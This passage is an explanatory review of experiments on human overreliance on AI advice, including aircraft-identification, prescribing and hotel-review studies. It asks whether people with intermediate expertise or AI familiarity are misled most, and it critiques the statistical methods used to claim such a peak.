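# Does overreliance on AI advice peak among users with intermediate expertise?

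## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's wrong advice when the person could have done better without it. For example, a doctor overrelies on software if she would have diagnosed a cancer but drops the diagnosis because the software found nothing. Researchers disagree about who overrelies most. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults identified aircraft with and without help, and reliance on AI was highest among people with moderate familiarity with AI. One might instead expect it to be highest among beginners, who have the least knowledge to check the advice against.

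Whether overreliance peaks at intermediate expertise affects who should get safeguards. Suppose a hospital double-checks the work of its newest staff and lets everyone else use an AI tool unsupervised. If people with a little knowledge are misled most often, the hospital is checking the wrong people, and a short introductory course on AI could make matters worse by moving cautious beginners into the group at risk. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend qualification standards for users of automated systems, but also warn that slight familiarity with a technology can lead to overconfidence in it. If they are right, a standard that requires only slight familiarity would certify some people who trust the technology too much.

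The opposite mistake is underreliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Automation bias, an older term common in medicine and defence, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it produces overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring decisions, quotes a widely repeated definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Most advice experiments give people explicit advice on every case, so they detect errors of commission far better than errors of omission.

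People can also rely on advice they don't trust, since reliance is a behavior and trust is a feeling. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, tested 26 British general practitioners on a simulated prescribing aid. Four of them said afterwards that they had found it unreliable, but all four had changed prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two had replaced right answers with wrong ones.

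### Answer, advice, answer again

Goddard's experiment followed what is now the standard design. For each of 20 short written cases, the doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it on a six-point scale. The doctor then saw a prescription from the simulated system, which was right on 14 cases and deliberately wrong on the other six, picked at random. Finally, the doctor kept or changed the first prescription and rated their confidence again.

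A good AI system errs too rarely for a short experiment to catch many people following its errors, so researchers make up wrong advice or select cases the system got wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a model that could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones 86% of the time, but they chose the reviews so that the model misclassified half of those participants saw. Participants weren't told how accurate the model was and got no feedback during the main task.

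To measure overreliance, an experiment needs to record each person's answer before they see the AI's advice. Without that first answer, a researcher who sees someone agree with wrong advice cannot know whether the advice changed the person's mind or the person was already wrong. If each answer and each piece of advice is either right or wrong, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can combine in eight ways. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four combinations in which the advice confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

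Other experiments show the advice alongside the case, as much software does in practice. This avoids a concern about the two-step design, that making people commit to an answer first may force them to do thinking they would otherwise skip. But it leaves no record of each person's unaided answer, so researchers have to compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under correct advice or no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in these terms, with readers at three levels of experience. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. Twenty recorded an answer before showing the advice, four showed the advice immediately, and two of these did both.

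### One user over a hundred trials

Suppose a user sorts 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. She is right 60% of the time on her own, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The breakdown below shows her first answers, the AI's advice, and what she does next.

| First answer | Advice | Trials | Switches | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 28 | 28 |
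| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 31 | 85 |

Every measure in common use is calculated from these counts. In the last column below, her first answers and the advice are the same, but she switches only 12 times. Nine of those switches are harmful, meaning that she changes a right first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice.

| Measure | Calculation | 31 switches, 3 harmful | 12 switches, 9 harmful |
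|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | All switches ÷ all trials | 31/100 = 31% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Harmful switch rate | Harmful switches ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 3/12 = 25% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Accuracy under wrong advice | Right final answers ÷ trials with wrong advice | 9/20 = 45% | 3/20 = 15% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | 28/32 = 88% | 3/32 = 9% |
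| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 9/12 = 75% | 3/12 = 25% |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all trials | 85% | 54% |

In the first version she changes her mind on nearly a third of the reviews, and 28 of the 31 changes are improvements. She ends up more accurate than she or the AI would have been alone, which is the test Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance. In the second version she switches less than half as often but makes three times as many harmful switches. The switching rate alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is overreliant. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, that separate helpful switches from harmful ones.

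The rate of overreliance depends on the denominator, which matters when comparing studies. Her three harmful switches are 25% of her chances to make one, 15% of the trials with wrong advice and 3% of all trials. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts any final answer that agrees with wrong advice as overreliance. By that method her score is 11 out of 20, or 55%, because it also includes the eight reviews that she and the AI both got wrong, even though she would have got them wrong without the AI.

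If she could not tell good advice from bad at all, her best policy would be to follow it every time. Her accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, but her relative self-reliance would be zero, and each of the 12 right answers she gave up would count as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that have no detectable pattern, and keep case-by-case scoring for tasks where a person could in principle spot many of the errors. Calibrated deference, which means following advice as often as its reliability relative to one's own warrants, can therefore include some overreliance.

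Final accuracy has a related weakness, because when advice is mostly right, people who follow it more will usually score higher even if they have become no better at noticing its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Showing participants that the AI's separate readings of the photographs and the specifications agreed made them follow the advice more, whether or not it was right.

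In Goddard's study, 26 doctors gave 520 answers and switched on 117 of them, or 22.5%. They went from wrong to right 68 times and from right to wrong 27 times. The other 22 switches didn't change whether the answer was right, which can happen when doctors type prescriptions freely. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but the doctors would have scored 70% by copying the system. The 27 harmful switches amount to 5.2% of all answers and 17.3% of the 156 answers with wrong advice. Neither figure is the harmful switch rate as defined above, but that rate can be estimated, because about half of all first answers were right. If that share was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, the doctors abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and corrected fewer than 40% of their wrong answers when the advice was right.

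The hotel-review experiment had similar results. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. They rejected advice that would have corrected them far more often than they let bad advice mislead them. Underreliance was the more frequent mistake in both experiments, but this does not show whether more suspicion of AI would have reduced accuracy. Goddard's doctors gained from the advice on balance, so a safeguard that only made them warier would probably have made them less accurate. The participants sorting reviews had no such gain to lose. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time after seeing the advice, which was wrong on half the reviews.

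### Three things called expertise

The question of who overrelies is also confusing because "expertise" can mean at least three things. Task skill is how accurately a person does the task without help, and researchers can only know it by testing it. Experience is years of practice, training grade or credentials, which researchers often use as a stand-in for skill. AI familiarity is what a person knows about AI and how much they have used it. Horowitz and Kahn, for instance, scored people's background in AI separately from their accuracy in practice rounds.

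The same person can count as an expert, an intermediate or a novice, depending on how a study measures expertise. A radiologist who has spent most of her thirty-year career reading bone images might do only moderately well on a test set of mammograms, far behind a colleague five years out of training who reads little else. If she has never used an AI tool, she would be in the top group by years of practice, the middle group by test score and the bottom group by AI familiarity. If she then repeatedly abandoned right answers because of wrong AI advice, her results could be used as evidence that any of the three groups is vulnerable to overreliance.

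Switching is not always a good measure of overreliance. Goddard's doctors had between 2 and 40 years of clinical experience, and years of practice had no significant correlation with the accuracy of their first answers. Those with less experience switched significantly more often. They also made more harmful switches, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and with only 27 harmful switches the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A reader who treated switching as overreliance would conclude that Goddard had shown junior doctors to be misled more, when the data are only weak evidence of this.

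Much of the most careful measurement of reliance also provides little evidence about professionals, because the participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### What a middle peak would look like

A middle peak means that people with intermediate expertise are misled more than people with less or more expertise. On a graph of the harmful switch rate against expertise, the line would rise and then fall.

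Comparing only two groups cannot reveal a peak in the middle. For example, suppose equally large groups of beginners, intermediates and experts have harmful switch rates of 20%, 35% and 20%. If a researcher splits these people at the median level of expertise, each half contains one outer group and half of the intermediates. Both halves then have a rate of 25%, and the researcher reports that expertise makes no difference. If the three rates are instead 30%, 35% and 10%, the less expert half has a rate of about 32% and the more expert half about 18%. The researcher would then probably report that less expert people are misled more, even though intermediates are misled most.

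A study needs at least three levels of expertise to detect a peak in the middle. A rank correlation cannot replace this comparison, because it picks up a steady rise or a steady fall and can come out near zero when a rise and a fall cancel. Goddard used two experience groups and a rank correlation, so the study could not have detected any middle peak among those doctors.

When expertise is a continuous score, researchers can test for a peak directly. Horowitz and Kahn added the square of their AI background score to a regression, which allows the fitted curve to rise and then fall. A squared term can also be significant when the curve only flattens out, so the turning point has to lie well inside the range of the data, with enough people beyond it to show a decline. The choice of outcome matters just as much. Horowitz and Kahn's main outcome was any changed answer, whether the advice was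 right or wrong. A peak in that measure could mean that people with intermediate expertise are more easily misled, or only that they take more advice of both kinds.

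## Nine thousand adults and a group of West Point cadets: identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment is the most direct evidence that reliance on AI peaks among people with a middling background in it. Adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, saw advice, and answered again. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later repeated the experiment with West Point cadets (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). People with a middling background in AI changed their answers slightly more often than people with none. It is much less certain that they changed them more often than people with a strong background, or that wrong advice misled them more.

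### The task and the advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose members of the public, arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice and that there was no reason to think the public would do it differently. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right.

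Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After answering, they saw a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

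The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so it was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser supposedly was. The participants did little better in practice, averaging 2.65 right answers in five rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Most of them therefore had little skill with which to judge the advice, and many of the right answers they gave up must have been lucky guesses.

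Random advice makes the switching rate easier to interpret because it contradicts everyone about equally often. Suppose a skilled participant gets eight of ten aircraft right at first. Advice that is right half the time will contradict, on average, four of the eight right answers and one of the two wrong ones, five in all. It will also contradict an average of five answers from someone who guesses and gets five right. A group that switches more often must therefore be more willing to accept contrary advice.

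### Scoring people's background in AI

The AI background index runs from 0 to 1 and combines three scores. Familiarity, weighted two fifths, is how much people had heard or read about AI. Experience, also weighted two fifths, covers programming and the use of applications such as translation websites, including whether people realized that these use AI. Knowledge, the score on two quiz questions, is weighted one fifth. Horowitz and Kahn gave it less weight because the questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both correctly.

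People can reach the same total in different ways. Someone with half marks for both familiarity and experience but zero on the quiz scores 0.40, as does someone with a perfect quiz, half marks for familiarity and no experience. The theory behind the experiment is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, but a middling score doesn't always mean that someone has a little knowledge.

Most participants scored low. The median was 0.196, the mean was about 0.23, and three quarters scored below roughly 0.313. The preprint gives two figures for the highest score, 0.86 and 0.90.

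### A five-point rise and an uncertain fall

Horowitz and Kahn predicted in their preregistration that people with the least background in AI would be averse to it, those in the middle would rely on it too much, and those with the most would rely on it about as much as they should. They tested this with a regression that included the index and its square, along with country, age, education and other characteristics. The table gives the predicted switching rates after AI advice, for the whole index and for each of its components.

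| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four curves rise and then fall. The rise is steepest for familiarity, which measures exposure to the subject more than understanding of it. These figures come from the 2023 preprint. Horowitz and Kahn describe the same overall pattern in the abstract of the 2024 journal version.

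The differences are small. AI background and all the other characteristics together do little to predict who switches (the model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.007). The figures in the right-hand column also rest on little data, since only 25 people got the top knowledge score by answering both questions correctly, and nobody got the top score on the whole index.

The coefficients show why. The model predicts the log-odds of switching, a transformation of the probability that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. If *x* is a person's index score, background in AI changes the log-odds by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*². Starting from the 20% predicted for people with no background, this formula gives 16% only when *x* is 1.0, a score that no participant reached. At 0.86 it gives about 19%, which is almost the same as the starting figure.

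The same coefficients give a turning point of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. More than three quarters of participants scored below that, so they were on the rising part of the fitted curve. In the unadjusted averages, however, switching peaked at a lower index of around 0.2, close to the median, then declined and leveled off above 0.313.

The adjustment for country may explain part of this discrepancy. If people in one country had middling scores and switched a lot, the raw averages could show a peak even though background made no difference within any country. The regression also used only 26,214 of the 39,903 identifications made with AI advice, probably because it dropped people who hadn't answered the questions on politics or attitudes to AI. The discrepancy could also come from the squared term itself.

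### Why a significant squared term doesn't establish a peak

Adding a squared term to a regression fits a parabola to the data, and a parabola that rises and flattens must eventually fall, even if the data don't. Suppose people who know nothing about AI switch 20% of the time and everyone else switches 25% of the time, however much they know. Switching then rises and stays level, with no peak. The last column below shows the result of fitting a parabola to these invented data.

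| AI background | Share of people | True switching rate | Fitted switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20.7% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 25% | 24.2% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 25% | 25.9% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 25% | 24.1% |
| 1.0 | 0% | no data | 20.5% |

The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.50, then falls almost to its starting level by 1.0. With as many observations as Horowitz and Kahn had, the squared term would be highly significant. The false peak appears because 95% of these people score 0.4 or less. The best-fitting parabola therefore follows the steep rise and flattening in that range, even though this causes errors at higher scores, where there are only 5% of people.

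In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025), a behavioral scientist who specializes in research methods, found this problem in a published study of AI use and creativity at work. The study reported that workers were most creative at a moderate level of AI use. On its seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the workers scored below 2 and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. When Simonsohn removed everyone who scored below 2, creativity no longer declined among heavy users, even though all of them were still in the data.

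A larger sample doesn't help, because the error comes from assuming the wrong shape. Simulations in *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) showed that, under realistic conditions, a regression with a squared term can produce a peak every time for a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data, but Horowitz and Kahn could have preregistered their prediction and still found a false peak.

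Simonsohn instead estimates two straight lines, one for scores below a breakpoint and one for scores above it. To show a middle peak, the first line must slope upward and the second downward, and both slopes must be statistically significant. The lines don't have to meet, since each measures only the average slope on its side. The result depends on where the breakpoint falls, so *Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) includes an algorithm for setting it, called Robin Hood because it strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In the invented example, the first line would rise and the second would be flat, so the test would correctly find no peak.

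When Simonsohn applied this test to the creativity study, the supposed peak was far from significant (p = 0.81). A peak in Horowitz and Kahn's data might be significant, because their raw averages do decline after the median. The test could show that this decline is more than noise, but a null result would not rule out a peak, since few participants had high scores and a real decline among them could be hard to detect. For now, the evidence that people with some background in AI switch more than people with none is stronger than the evidence that switching falls among those with more.

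### Taking more advice or being misled more

Even if the peak in switching is real, the switches could be helpful ones. On the fitted curve, participants with the least and the most background in AI switched at nearly the same rate, about 20% and 19%. Yet Horowitz and Kahn describe the first group as slightly averse to algorithms and the second as relying on AI more appropriately. The switching rate alone can't support both descriptions.

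An analysis in the preprint's appendix does separate helpful switches from harmful ones. Among participants who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, about half of the switches after AI advice corrected a mistake for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. The harmful share therefore fell from about 50% to about 30%.

Combining this result with the fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how often people were misled. The calculation below assumes that the harmful share fell steadily as AI background increased and did not depend on practice scores.

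| AI background | Switching rate | Harmful share of switches | Harmful switches as a share of AI-advised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 45% | 11% |
| 0.42 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.86 | 19% | 30% | 6% |

On these assumptions, the middle peak almost disappears. People with a middling background took more advice than people with none, but were slightly better at choosing which advice to take, so they made about as many harmful switches. Only people with the most background made clearly fewer. The peak would return if the harmful share stayed at 50% up to the middle of the range and fell only after that. Harmful switches would then rise from 10% of answers to more than 12% before declining.

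Horowitz and Kahn could find out which is right without a new experiment. They recorded every first answer, piece of advice and final answer, so they could plot the harmful switch rate against AI background.

### Skill at the task

The practice rounds give a measure of task skill for the same people, and it shows a different pattern. Participants who got no practice rounds right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice. Those who got all five right switched 18% of the time. Because the advice contradicted about half of everyone's first answers, these figures suggest that the least skilled accepted about half of the contrary advice they saw, and the most skilled a little over a third. (This assumes that people rarely switched when the advice agreed with them.)

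The most skilled participants also switched more often when the AI was described as well tested (about 20% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (16%). The description made little difference to people with low practice scores. But when the adviser was a human analyst described as well trained, people switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants had just seen how well they did. But the score also measures skill, and the experiment can't separate the two. People who scored well might have been better at recognizing aircraft features that contradicted the advice, or seeing their score might only have made them more stubborn.

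Five rounds are also too few to measure skill well. If all 9,016 participants had guessed, about 280 would have got every round right and about 280 every round wrong. The scores varied only slightly more than guessing would produce (a standard deviation of 1.21, against 1.12), so most of the differences in people's scores come from luck. If skill does reduce switching, a longer test would probably show a larger gap than 25% against 18%.

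The range of skill was also narrow, since nearly everyone was a novice at identifying aircraft. The results suggest that reliance falls as novices get better at a task, but they don't show whether the same is true of trained observers.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets taking a required course in international relations. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the experiment for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 participants in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

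The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the matched public. They also knew more about AI, and 33 of them (14%) answered both quiz questions correctly. They switched 14% of the time when they saw advice, compared with 23% for the public.

The main comparison covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. The public did so in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0%. These totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice. The advice was right in half of those rounds, so both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they saw it. In a separate analysis of 870 trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of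 the time and the public 18.2%.

Even those figures include trials in which the person's first answer was already wrong, so wrong advice could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, the harmful switch rate was roughly 10% for the cadets and 35% for the public. The public may have improved after practice, which would lower its rate. But the cadets' advantage probably grows when only trials that began with a right answer are counted, because more of the cadets' first answers were right.

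The denominators matter even more for underreliance. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected nearly 90% of the right advice. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. This would be more common among the cadets, who were more often right to begin with. The cadets could therefore have accepted corrections more readily than the public and still had nearly the same score.

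### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and education in AI made the cadets better judges of advice, but say they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence, since the experiment had no group of untrained cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

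The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were better at the task, and they were all at one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public.

Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots based on large language models had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still works because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much either. But reliance also depends on what people expect of AI. Three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made young people everywhere more cautious, so a public sample from 2025 might have behaved more like the cadets.

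AI background did not explain the difference, since it had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). Practice scores had no significant effect either, although five practice rounds are again a poor measure of skill.

This result isn't evidence against a middle peak, because the model included only a linear term for AI background, and a rise and a fall can cancel out in a linear term just as they can in a rank correlation. The model also included a separate term for being a cadet, which absorbed the average difference between the two groups, including any part due to the cadets' greater knowledge of AI.

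Kahn and colleagues nevertheless read the cadets' results as consistent with the original curve, arguing that cadets start further along it, toward accurate calibration. Whether they do depends on the version of the curve. The cadets' average AI background was 0.41 on a revised index that gave knowledge more weight, and would be about 0.39 with the original weights. The raw averages from the first experiment peak near 0.2, well below the typical cadet's score, but the fitted curve peaks at 0.42, almost exactly at that score. If the fitted curve is right, the cadets should have switched slightly more often than the matched public, but they switched far less.

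## Whether overconfidence from a little knowledge leads to overreliance

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to peak at middling familiarity because they thought a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The argument has three steps:

1. People with a little knowledge overrate what they know, more than people with none or people with a lot.
2. People who overrate what they know check advice less.
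3. People with a little knowledge therefore accept wrong AI advice most often.

The little knowledge could be about the task or about AI. A medical student who has just finished a cardiology course might overrate her ability to read heart traces, while someone who has read a few articles about chatbots might overrate his ability to tell when one is wrong. Most of the evidence that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence concerns knowledge of a task or subject. But people who are overconfident about a task seem more likely to reject AI advice than to accept it.

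### Beginners who have seen a few cases

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies of how confidence grows with learning. In four of them, participants learned tasks such as diagnosing made-up "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect clues, and participants found out after every case whether they had been right (Dunning and a co-author, *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple*, 2022).

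Participants were cautious at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble" and trace it to theories that participants built on too little evidence. For example, someone who sees two patients with a rash and the same disease might decide that a rash always means that disease. Later cases contradicted some of these theories, and confidence leveled off for a while as accuracy improved.

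The other two studies compared people of different ages. Sanchez and Dunning found that self-ratings of financial literacy surged among young adults, then leveled off until late adulthood, when they rose again. Actual financial knowledge rose slowly throughout. In both kinds of study, overconfidence shrank because knowledge caught up with confidence, not because confidence fell.

The beginner's bubble differs from the better-known Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate their performance most. If overconfidence caused overreliance, the Dunning-Kruger effect would imply that the least skilled people overrely most, with no peak in the middle. Both findings can be true because Kruger and Dunning tested everyday abilities such as logic and grammar. Even the lowest scorers had years of experience with these, whereas someone diagnosing a first zombie patient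 is a true beginner.

Luck can also produce part of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Suppose three equally skilled people each expect to get five out of ten questions right. One is unlucky and gets three, one gets five, and one is lucky and gets seven. The lowest scorer seems to have overestimated himself by two and the highest scorer to have underestimated herself by two, although all three judged their skill correctly.

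Courses can make people overconfident too. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, asked students how familiar they were with finance terms, some of them bogus. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with the bogus terms than students in a control class. A class in psychology and law had a similar effect, which was still present two years later.

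Students who take finance might already differ from other students, so Atir and Dunning also randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. The GPS training made people claim more knowledge of bogus GPS terms. This is good evidence that a little knowledge causes overconfidence, but it compares beginners only with people who know less, so it doesn't show whether further study would reduce the overconfidence.

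### Wrong answers in place of "don't know"

To find a peak in overconfidence, researchers need people with a wide range of knowledge. Lackner, Francisco and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years. The surveys asked whether scientific statements were true or false and allowed "don't know" as an answer, so Lackner and colleagues treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence. By this measure, overconfidence was highest at intermediate levels of knowledge.

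*A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019), an early version of the work, uses European data from 84,469 interviews in 34 countries, with 13 true-or-false questions. Wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores. These wrong answers suggest overconfidence, because people who knew exactly what they knew would have answered "don't know" instead.

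One advantage of the measure is that people don't have to rate their own confidence. Its weakness is that people who guess on true-or-false questions get about half of them right, which raises their knowledge score. The table shows five invented people taking a 12-question quiz.

| Facts known | When unsure | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Admits it | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | Guesses | 6 | 6 | 0 |
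| 6 | Admits it | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | Guesses | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | Never unsure | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Among these people, knowing a little doesn't make anyone more likely to guess. One of the two who know nothing guesses, as does one of the two who know six facts. But a researcher who sees only their answers would find no errors at a score of 0, an average of three at both 6 and 9, and none at 12. The researcher would classify the person who knows nothing and always guesses as having intermediate knowledge.

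Lackner and colleagues compare wrong answers with "don't know" answers, which adjusts for high scorers having few questions left to get wrong. But the middle group still includes guessers, so guessing could account for some of the rise from low to intermediate scores.

It probably doesn't account for all of it. The researchers also ran a new survey with two direct measures of confidence, which confirmed that confidence grows faster than knowledge, according to LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from the Portuguese research institute that led the study. Clinicians who answered 12 questions about statistics showed a similar pattern in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*. Their average confidence passed 50 on a 100-point scale among those with only three right answers, reached 80 among those with seven, and stayed around there among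 those who did better.

Other subjects may differ. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports that confidence rose with knowledge in a test about Covid (r = 0.26), and that the people who knew least were relatively unsure of themselves. LIP also reports the researchers' warning that their measure might not apply outside science or to tests that penalize wrong answers heavily. This matters for AI advice because someone who guesses freely in a survey might be much more careful when a mistake could harm a patient.

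People probably become overconfident soon after they start learning something. The evidence that overconfidence peaks at an intermediate level, rather than early on, is weaker.

### Overrating oneself and overrating the AI

Overconfident people check less in some situations. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) cites research in which highly confident physicians made more diagnostic errors than less confident ones and spent less time considering rarer conditions. But those physicians were failing to check their own answers, and when an AI system disagrees with someone, confidence in their own answer gives them a reason to keep it.

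The user who sorted 100 hotel reviews disagreed with the AI on 44 of them, and the AI was right on 32 of these. If she overrates her own skill so much that she keeps all her answers, she will be underreliant, making no harmful switches but missing 32 corrections. If she overrates the AI so much that she switches every time, she will be overreliant and make all 12 harmful switches.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested how self-assessment relates to reliance. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logic problems and recorded their answers before and after AI advice. After the first six problems, four of which the AI got right, participants estimated their own score. The researchers then grouped them by whether they had underestimated or overestimated it.

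| Average for each group | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated themselves switched much less often than the others and accepted far fewer corrections. This is the opposite of what the argument for a middle peak needs. Their caution didn't protect them from bad advice, though, since their relative self-reliance was no higher than that of people who judged themselves accurately. (It was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

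The self-reliance figures are hard to interpret. Only two of the six problems came with wrong advice, and many of the weaker participants must have got both wrong on their own, so they had no right answer to stick to. If the averages count them as zero, the low figure for overestimators partly reflects their lack of skill.

A more serious problem is that people estimated their scores after seeing the advice. Suppose two people each solve two problems alone, and the AI then offers each of them correct answers to two more. One accepts the corrections and gets four right, while the other rejects them and gets two right. If both believe they got four right, only the second counts as an overestimator. Rejecting good advice can therefore make someone an overestimator, even if overconfidence wasn't the reason for rejecting it.

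He and colleagues also tried to change people's view of their own ability. About half the participants worked through four problems in a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes, then did six more problems with AI advice. Those who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51%, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%, perhaps because the tutorial gave them too much confidence in themselves or too little in the AI.

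But luck would produce the same pattern. People who underestimated their score on six questions had often been lucky, and people who overestimated it had often been unlucky, so both groups would have moved toward the average without a tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance.

### Confidence measured before the advice

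*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) avoided the problem with self-estimates by measuring confidence first. Two hundred Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could choose to see a plan written by ChatGPT. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning, in the AI's information and in their ability to work with AI on the task.

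Colombatto and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their own planning asked for the AI's plan less often and copied less of it when they saw it. People who were more confident in the AI did the reverse. The researchers combined participants' confidence in the AI with their confidence in working with it because the two were so closely related (r = 0.77). The results therefore can't show whether people's trust in AI or their belief that they use it well matters more.

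The researchers also tested how carefully people checked the AI's plans by removing one important step from each. People who declined the AI's help included that step in 30% of their plans, compared with only 15% for people who asked for help. Neither confidence in oneself nor confidence in the AI made a difference to whether people included it. Few people included the step, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of confidence. The result tentatively suggests that confidence affects whether people take advice more than how carefully they check it.

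Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a survey in which Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. These results are self-reported, but they are consistent with the experiments. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* also describes too little self-confidence as a known cause of automation bias.

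### People who think they understand AI

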